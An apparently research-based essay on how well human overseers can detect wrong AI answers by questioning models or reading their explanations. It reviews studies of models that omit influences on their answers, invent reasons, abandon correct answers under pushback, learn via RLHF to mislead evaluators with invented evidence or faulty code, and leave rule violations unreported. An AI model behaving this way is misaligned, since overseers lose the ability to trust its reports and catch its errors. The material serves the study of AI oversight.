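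Further questions may still not test the answer. One follow-up to an explanation of why dinosaurs swallowed stones was how much of the stomach the stones took up. Anyone who asks this has already accepted the reason given for swallowing them. Accepting an explanation and building on it is often sensible for someone who wants to learn, and *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (Lombrozo and Liquin, 2023) argues that people's imperfect sense of what an explanation has taught them can still help them learn. But an overseer has to check the answer, and she could ask a dozen such questions without any of them being able to show that it was false.

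### Deciding when to stop looking

In 2004, Glenn Browne and Mitzi Pitts published a study of how systems analysts decide that they have asked enough questions. Systems analysts question the future users of a software system to find out what it has to do. The study described several rules that analysts use to decide when to stop, and found that the choice of rule affected the amount and quality of the information they gathered.

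Some analysts stop asking questions when they have covered every item on a mental list. Others stop when they feel they have gathered enough in total, which is close to the satisfaction rule. Still others stop when the answers no longer add anything new, or when their picture of the problem stops changing.

If an AI repeats a wrong answer in different words, most of these rules will soon lead the overseer to stop questioning it, because the replies add nothing new and her picture of the matter stays the same. If she counts each repetition as more evidence, she will also feel that she has gathered enough. A list can keep her questioning for longer if she wrote it before the conversation and it includes a check that the wrong answer would fail. The conference organizer's list of requirements has this advantage.

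People also search less thoroughly when they seldom find anything. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like an airport screener looking for weapons, and varied how often a tool was present. The last two columns of the table below apply the miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Targets in 1,000 images | Missed in 1,000 images |
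|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

When targets were rare, people gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find one. The overseer of an AI that is right 99% of the time is in a similar position to the people in the bottom row. If the same rates held, she would catch 70% of its errors, compared with 93% for an AI that was wrong half the time. She would miss fewer errors in total because the AI would make fewer, but each error would be more likely to get past her, and she would have more reason to trust what she had checked.

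Some of this is reasonable, because a person who has looked at hundreds of harmless images has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. It becomes dangerous when missing something would do far more harm than looking longer, as with a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect is a real failure to see rare targets. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their previous response, and many of the misses disappeared. People had seen the target but had pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with simulated baggage scans, a harder task, in which rare targets still caused more misses. The searchers had mainly become readier to answer that nothing was there (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms), while their sensitivity had changed much less. Short bursts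 of frequent targets, with feedback, helped reduce the misses.

Overseers could get similar practice from sessions in which someone plants known errors among the AI's answers. But extra time may help them less than it helps baggage screeners. A screener who looks longer at a scan has a fair chance of seeing a hidden weapon, and no one is reassuring her that the bag is safe. An overseer who keeps questioning an AI may hear only more reassurance and get no closer to the error.

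### Why questioning makes people more believable

In 1989 David Buller and colleagues analysed 148 experimental conversations in which some participants probed their partner for more information and then judged the partner's honesty. Contrary to common sense, probing did not help them tell liars from truth-tellers. People who probed thought their partners more truthful, whether or not those partners were lying. The correlation between probing and judged honesty was 0.22, and it was 0.57 in another experiment that Buller's group published in 1991.

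Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, named this the probing effect. In the earlier studies they reviewed, it appeared among strangers and among people who knew each other, and even when the person judging had reason to be suspicious. It also appeared in people who only watched the questioning.

The favoured explanation at the time was that people who are questioned notice the suspicion and adjust their behaviour to seem honest. Levine and McCornack doubted this because six of the nine relevant changes in behaviour that earlier researchers had found should have made people look more deceptive. In Buller's experiments, people who were probed paused more and made more speech errors, which observers usually take as signs of lying.

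To test the explanation directly, Levine and McCornack needed to vary the questioning while keeping the answers the same.

1. They had 17 students fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes, then changed two of each student's four answers by half the length of the scale. In a videotaped interview, the student had to defend the two false answers as well as the two true ones.
2. After each answer, the interviewer asked the student to say a little more about why they had answered that way.
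3. The researchers chose eight interviews about the same questionnaire item, four with a lie and four with the truth, and made several versions of the tape by editing the sound. One kept the neutral question. Others replaced it with a supportive question or a hostile one, in which the interviewer doubted that the student had really given that answer. A further version had no question at all.
4. They showed each of 337 viewers one version and asked how truthful the students were.

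Viewers judged the students to be more honest when they heard them being questioned, although the students behaved identically in every version. So the effect doesn't require the person being questioned to do anything to seem more honest.

Levine and McCornack also tested whether questioning makes people more confident that they can spot a lie, and therefore more trusting, but the data did not support this either. The remaining explanation was a mental shortcut they called the probing heuristic, in which people assume that someone who has been questioned and has come up with an answer is probably honest. A second study, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results and a third, with 143, supported the idea, so the evidence for the heuristic is weaker than the evidence against the other explanations.

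For someone questioning an AI, the result from the edited tapes matters more than which explanation is right. The students' words were the same with and without the question, so the question gave viewers no new evidence about who was lying, yet it made them more trusting. An overseer who gives credit to empty reassurances makes the same error, and these viewers made it just by watching.

The comparison has limits. The students lied about an attitude, which no record could contradict, and a liar could easily answer the interviewer's request for "a little bit more" without making a mistake. That request was the kind of clarifying question that gets no credit in Zhang and colleagues' protocol. The experiments show what happens when people treat such questions as tests, and better questions might expose more lies.

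### When questioning exposes lies

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, let experts ask whatever they liked. As Jarrett (2014) explains in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. When the researcher left the room, they had a chance to look at the answers. An experienced interrogator then interviewed each student for about four minutes. He asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might cheat, and what their partner would say when interviewed.

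He judged all 33 students correctly, but only four had cheated, so he would have been right about 29 of them, or 88%, by calling everyone honest. The second experiment is more informative because cheating occurred in 40 of its 89 quiz sessions. Five US federal agents, each using their own style, correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 87 of the 89 interviews, or 97.8%. They also identified the right culprit, or correctly found that there was none, in 95.5% of the interviews.

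Most of that success came from confessions. All four cheaters confessed in the first experiment, as did 34 of the 40 in the second, and no innocent student confessed in either. Someone who believed every confession in the second experiment and called everyone else honest would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93%. The agents got only four more right. They were good at getting cheaters to confess, which is a different skill from telling true denials from false ones.

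The experts' questions drew out information that untrained viewers could also use. Students who watched tapes of the interviews were right 79.1% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second. Viewers of Levine and McCornack's tapes also only watched, but the questions they heard did little to separate liars from truth-tellers.

More than the questions had changed. A cheater who had just got a hard question right had to explain how, and the interviewer knew exactly what kind of dishonesty to look for. The question about the partner also reminded the student that someone else had seen what happened. The interviewer threatened an investigation if the student had cheated to sabotage the research, but suggested that cheating for money would not be so bad. According to *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), a press release on Medical Xpress, earlier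 researchers who let experts question people had either scripted the questions or ruled out seeking confessions, and accuracy had stayed near chance. No untrained interviewers questioned these students, so the results can't separate the effect of expertise from that of a favourable setting.

Another set of experiments better isolates the effect of the questions. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports that useful questions repeatedly brought accuracy above 70%, for both students and experienced judges. In two further experiments, the questioning misled federal investigators but not students. Across three sets of questions, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%. So questioning can make judgments less accurate, and professional experience doesn't always prevent this. In the press release, Levine says that bad questions can also make honest people look guilty.

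The warning applies to AI more readily than the 97.8% figure does. A student who cheated knows it and can admit it, but an AI that has learned something false may have no hidden knowledge of the truth for a question to bring out. The AI can also give a plausible account of how it reached an answer as easily when the answer is wrong as when it is right, whereas a student under pressure has to invent one on the spot. The overseer also usually has no single suspicion to pursue, because the answer could be wrong in many ways.

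The interviewers' reliance on what others had seen is easier to copy. In *Active Deception Detection*, Levine (2014) lists fact-checking as one way to detect lies, alongside prompting telltale signs and encouraging honest admissions. He notes that people in most experiments, including those with active questioning, do only slightly better than chance. *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his research, reports an average accuracy of just under 54% across experiments. He adds that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or contradicting evidence. An overseer can look for such evidence before she accepts an answer, but she will usually have to look outside the conversation.

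## Tests of what AI models say when questioned

How much an overseer can learn from questioning an AI, without checking other sources, depends on whether the AI replies differently when its answer is wrong. Researchers can measure this without human overseers by asking a model scripted questions about its answers, which they already know to be right or wrong, and comparing the replies.

### When a model explains how it got an answer

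An overseer will often begin by asking how the model arrived at its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared one such explanation with the computation behind it. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

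That is the method schools teach, and it appears often in the text that models learn from. It is also a good way to check the sum. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a user may be able to check the content of an explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model produced the answer. But the reliability of the described method is not a reason to trust the answer when the model used a different one.

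Researchers usually measure how often models' explanations omit something that influenced the answer by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed misleading cues in a prompt but never mentioned them in their explanations. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the visible answer, on prompts containing hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged its influence at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of scoring the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

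Many users see only a model's answer, not its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) therefore searched the two separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer.

| Where the hint came up | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About 67% of the visible answers influenced by the hint did not mention it. Even if no uninfluenced answer mentioned it either, an omission would be only 1.5 times (1/0.67) as likely without the influence as with it. An overseer who could also read the reasoning would do better, because omission from both the reasoning and the answer would be up to 8.5 times (1/0.118) as likely without the influence. That figure is probably too high, because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can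 appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

Asking a model directly about an omission doesn't reliably reveal the cause either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted in the model's reasoning a reason to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein. The planted reasons kept the expected name off most lists. The researchers then asked the models why it was missing.

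The models disclosed the planted reason less often when it was extreme than when it was mild. When the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, they gave it as the real cause 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of the time. When it was a declared hatred of humans, the rates fell to 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9%. In many of the other replies, the models invented an explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Planted text is an artificial cause, however, and the lower rates for DeepSeek-R1 may partly reflect cases where it had ignored the planted reason.

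### When the user doubts the answer

A 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. Changing a wrong answer can be an improvement, so an overseer needs to know whether wrong answers change more often than right ones.

The opposite can happen in small models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that under pushback, two such models replaced right answers with wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but wrong answers with right ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, repeated the test on eight open models of different sizes. In the smallest Qwen model, pushback turned five right answers wrong for each wrong answer it corrected.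 In the largest, with 14 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.7. In the Llama models, it fell from 3.6 in the smallest to 1.0 in the largest.

Break-even is still a poor result for the overseer. Suppose a question has two options, the model's first answer is 75% likely to be right, and the overseer objects. The table shows how confident she should then be in the first answer. The top two rows are illustrative, and the others use rates that Huang and Zhang (2026) measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*.

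| Case | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Belief in first answer if it changes | Belief if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Nearly equal rates | 40% | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.6, "I don't think your answer is right" | 6% | 57% | 24% | 87% |
| Sonnet 4.6, "Are you sure?" | 4% | 38% | 24% | 82% |

In the second row, the model's first answer is still more likely to be correct than its replacement, even after the model has withdrawn it. An overseer who always objected once and then accepted the model's second answer would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 75% if she had accepted the first. But in the Sonnet rows, a change of answer is good evidence that the first answer was wrong.

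Sonnet's figures come from a narrow task. A program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model must say whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. Huang and Zhang replaced the model's first answer with their own derivation, which was either correct throughout or had an error inserted in one round, and then added the objection.

On the same task, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer. The difference was 16.5 percentage points after allowing for changes that happened without any pressure. In one transcript, it had correctly placed the counter, whose true final value was 87, below 93.5. After the user objected, it said it was recalculating carefully, but it wrote out none of the rounds and reported a final value of 94.

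Sonnet tended to redo the work after an objection. Without one, 15% of its replies contained written calculations. Under four of the six civil objections, 70% to 91% did, and between 85% and 94% of those replies ended on the correct side. An overseer can check whether a reply that announces a recalculation contains one, and whether the recalculation reaches the end. When models recalculated from scratch, more than 98% of replies got every written round right, and the mistakes were in final values that the models stated after they stopped writing out the rounds.

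The wording of the objection also affects how far a model moves. On moral questions with no agreed answer, GPT-5-mini moved 38 points when the user stated an opposing opinion but only 5 when the user said the answer seemed wrong. Haiku moved 13 points after the opposing opinion and 22 after being told the answer seemed wrong. An overseer who tries one kind of objection therefore learns little about how the model would respond to the other.

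A user's approval can also make a model less likely to correct an error. When Huang and Zhang planted a bare wrong value and asked only for a final answer, the two models they tested corrected it 11% and 41% of the time. When the user first endorsed the wrong answer, corrections fell to about zero. An overseer who tells an AI that its answer looks convincing may lose one of her remaining chances of hearing that it is wrong.

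Some newer models hardly ever change their answers. GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer to the moral questions in 2 of 24,000 replays. Such a model is less likely to abandon a right answer when a user objects, but if it keeps wrong answers just as firmly, its refusal to change is no evidence that an answer is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training models to resist pressure can make them worse at correcting themselves when a user supplies real evidence.

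### Longer conversations

Overseers may also suggest alternatives, as patients do when they ask whether a symptom could mean something else. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into such conversations. They first had the model choose between the right answer and a wrong one. In each later turn, they offered another wrong option and asked whether the model would keep its answer or switch.

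Most of the 17 models did worse when they chose between two options at a time over a conversation than when they saw all four or five at once, even though choosing between two is easier. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy was 57% with all the options shown at once and 41% at the end of the conversation. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, lost at most 2.5 points on any of the three question sets. It did worse when every option was wrong, as when a user keeps proposing wrong diagnoses. In those cases, it maintained the right response, "none of the above", to the end only 49% to 70% of the time.

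Guo and colleagues also measured what happened when a model had correctly answered "none of the above" and the user then suggested a right or wrong answer. On average, the models adopted 66% to 71% of right suggestions and 36% to 48% of wrong ones, depending on the question set. Agreement with the user's suggestion therefore had a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 1.8. For GPT-5.2 the ratio was between 4 and 22, so its agreement is much stronger evidence that the suggestion is right.

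Three Qwen 3 models each adopted right suggestions about half the time and wrong suggestions about as often. The researchers call this blind switching and attribute it to a tendency to agree with the user. The models may instead have had trouble with the format of the task, since their accuracy at the end of the conversations was close to 6% or 13%, roughly what tossing a coin at every turn would produce.

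### What training on approval does

The usual way to train models on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then use its predictions as the reward when training the original model. This also rewards wrong answers that raters find convincing, so it can narrow the gap between how often right and wrong answers satisfy an overseer.

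*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration with human evaluators. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages. Each answer came with a supporting argument, and they had three minutes to judge it. Ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and neither could question the model. The table covers problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

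| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% to 34.9% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% to 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% to 52.1% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In programming, they produced faulty code that passed the evaluators' tests. If evaluators had accepted 90% of right answers throughout, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance in the first row would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.4.

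These numbers are probably too high for ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained saw versions cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could hardly learn to do anything but sound right. When they fixed this in one of the two reading setups and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept the general concern about optimizing for approval.

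Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, has also appeared in products. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises a proposed mechanism, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out to characterize. In this account, replies that endorse the user's view tend to get high ratings, so the reward model learns to score endorsement itself highly, and training then strengthens the tendency to endorse.

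But models may acquire most of this tendency before approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The earlier stage had trained the models to imitate example replies, which may already teach a good deal of agreeableness, so a model with no preference training may still tell an overseer what she wants to hear. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with the user, whereas Wen and colleagues measured how convincing wrong answers were, so both results can be right.

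### Asking again in a fresh conversation

When an overseer repeats a question in the same conversation, the model's earlier answer influences the new one. On the hardest counter problems Huang and Zhang used, three models changed their answers at most 1.1% of the time when simply asked again. If the new answers had been independent of the old ones, 27% to 41% would have differed. The overseer might therefore take the repeated answer as a sign of certainty, even though a fresh conversation would have had a fair chance of producing the opposite answer.

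When a model's answers to the same question vary between fresh conversations, they are more likely to be wrong. In *Nature* in 2024, Farquhar and three colleagues reported a way to flag made-up answers by asking a model the same question several times, grouping answers with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the answers were spread. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the wrong one scored as more doubtful about 79% of the time. Unsettled answers also change more easily. Huang and Zhang found that objections moved a model nearly 40 points more on moral questions where its fresh answers were divided than on those where they were unanimous. The wording of an answer is a cruder sign that it is unsettled. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models were more likely to change their answers later if they had expressed more uncertainty at first or written longer answers.

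Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will give the same answer in two fresh conversations 68% of the time. Even 21 identical answers are consistent with a 13% chance of a different one. A model can also be consistently wrong. On 21 of the counter problems, Sonnet 4.6 gave some right and some wrong answers, and on seven of those most of its answers were wrong. Repeating a question exposes errors that vary from one conversation to the next, including some of the contradictions that people notice when they question an AI, but not a false belief that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

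### Training models to report their own faults

Developers can also train models to give more informative replies, for instance by rewarding answers that are easier to check or honest reports of what went wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to add a separate report after its answer on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. The model is therefore not penalized in training for admitting a fault, whereas under ordinary approval training an admission may well lower the score.

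Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of faults that went unreported must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. Training made the reports only modestly more honest.

The method suits faults that leave some trace in the model, such as taking a forbidden shortcut or presenting a guess as a fact. Like the students who confessed to cheating, the model must have something to admit. If it has learned a wrong date, it can give that date and still honestly report that it followed every instruction.

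## Experiments with explanations that people can only read

An AI's explanation can satisfy an overseer before she has asked anything. To study this, researchers show people an answer with a fixed explanation and have them accept or reject the answer without letting them ask questions. Everyone in a group reads the same text, so the results don't depend on how well each person asks questions. Many of these experiments also include a group that sees the answer without the explanation, so researchers can measure the explanation's effect.

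### Explanations before chatbots

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies the AI did better alone than with a person making the final decision. In one, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%. In such a study, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

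Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 remained in each group after screening.

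The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they saw an explanation of its answer. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

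Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw the explanation did 5 points better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. An overseer who can't judge the answers herself, and never finds out which were wrong, couldn't learn this way.

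### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations help people check facts. It used claims based on Wikipedia and written to fool readers, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. The 80 participants were split into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

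| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people who read the explanation were about as accurate as those who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They would have been right slightly more often, 78% of the time, if they had accepted every verdict without reading the explanation.

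People who read the arguments both for and against rejected ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read one side. But they also rejected its right verdicts more often, 27% of the time instead of 13%. Reading both sides seems to have made people more doubtful of ChatGPT's verdicts in general, without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Sensitivity (*d′*) comes to about 0.76 with both sides, 0.74 with one, and 0.91 with the passages alone, but groups of 16 are too small to settle such differences.

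Two other experiments asked people to accept or reject a language model's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The model answered four correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

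Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering college entrance exam. Their participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation that another model had written afterwards in support of the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against the answer.

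| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
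| | Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on the model whether or not it is right.

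Palod and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw the bare answer, but no more wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. If these differences are real, both made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgments of each kind of answer, so even a gap of 10 points could be chance. The main positive finding, the apparent advantage of the two-sided explanation over the bare answer, could also be chance.

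In both experiments, most of the benefit of a one-sided explanation came from greater acceptance of right answers. The detection rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% in one and from 45.8% to 42.0% in the other. Such an explanation can help someone who is too reluctant to use a good model, but it gives little help to an overseer whose job is to catch the model's errors.

### Whether satisfaction tracks the truth

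Both experiments also recorded something close to the satisfaction that leads people to stop asking questions under the satisfaction rule. Kim and colleagues let people either write a follow-up question or tick a box saying they were satisfied and would not ask one. Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers can calculate from Palod and colleagues' results how often people felt helped when the answer was right and when it was wrong.

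| Study | Shown with the answer | Satisfied or helped, answer right | Satisfied or helped, answer wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 29% | 35% | 0.8 |
| | Explanation | 72% | 72% | 1.0 |
| | Sources | 66% | 53% | 1.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 87% | 74% | 1.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 1.2 |
| | Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% | 1.1 |
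| | One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 1.0 |
| | Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 1.1 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio of satisfaction, which was about 1 for a one-sided explanation in both experiments. The explanation more than doubled the share of people who had no further questions, equally for right and wrong answers. If an overseer is 75% sure of an answer and then finds such an explanation satisfying, she should still be 75% sure. A ratio of 1.2 would raise that to only 78%.

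When people saw both an explanation and sources, they were twice as likely to want to ask more about a wrong answer (26%) as about a right one (13%). When they saw only an explanation, 28% wanted to ask more, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for the right answer to each question and for the wrong one, in the same format and at a similar length. Readers were equally satisfied with both explanations. This comes close to comparing true explanations with equally well-made false ones, which Liquin and Lombrozo had not done in their work on satisfying explanations.

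### The errors that readers notice

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The contradictions helped, but people still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one.

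Contradictions were also the main clue in the fact-checking experiment. Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation and still rejected a wrong verdict, 41% said that the explanation had contradicted itself. One explanation said that a claim about where a man had died and been buried was false, then gave places of death and burial that matched it. When an explanation was wrong but coherent, readers had little to help them spot the error. For example, ChatGPT supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by inventing the fact that the claim depended on. It said that he ranked third for career wins, but he ranked fifth.

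In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to see which kinds people notice. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

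| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, which they could check against the picture and the text. Most missed the omissions, and their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined. People probably notice fewer faults in ordinary use, because the question about errors prompted them to look for one. The results also measure how often people noticed faulty reasoning, not how often they would reject a wrong verdict, which they could do for other reasons.

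The researchers also made the reasoning sound more certain by adding words such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, although they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as when it was neutral. The researchers estimated that someone who would report an error half the time with a neutral tone would do so about 38% of the time with a confident one. This estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so the confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, whether or not there was one.

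A confident tone can mislead people because models also use it when they are wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o to add expressions of certainty or doubt to its answers to multiple-choice questions in five languages. About 15% of the answers it phrased with near certainty were wrong (from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin). These answers were only slightly more accurate than its more hesitant ones. In a second experiment, bilingual people saw a trivia question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident openings in every language tested. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people rely even more on plain statements with no sign of certainty or doubt, which is how models usually answer.

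Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which makes their answers more reliable on the whole but also removes the clue that readers in these experiments used most successfully.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

So far, explanations have done little to help people catch errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, a person checking an AI's argument about a reading passage has to read the passage, and could then answer the question herself.

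In their account, people either rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. They choose by weighing the effort of engaging against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check, and a correct answer is worth having. If any of these conditions fails, people may reasonably leave the explanation unread or unchecked.

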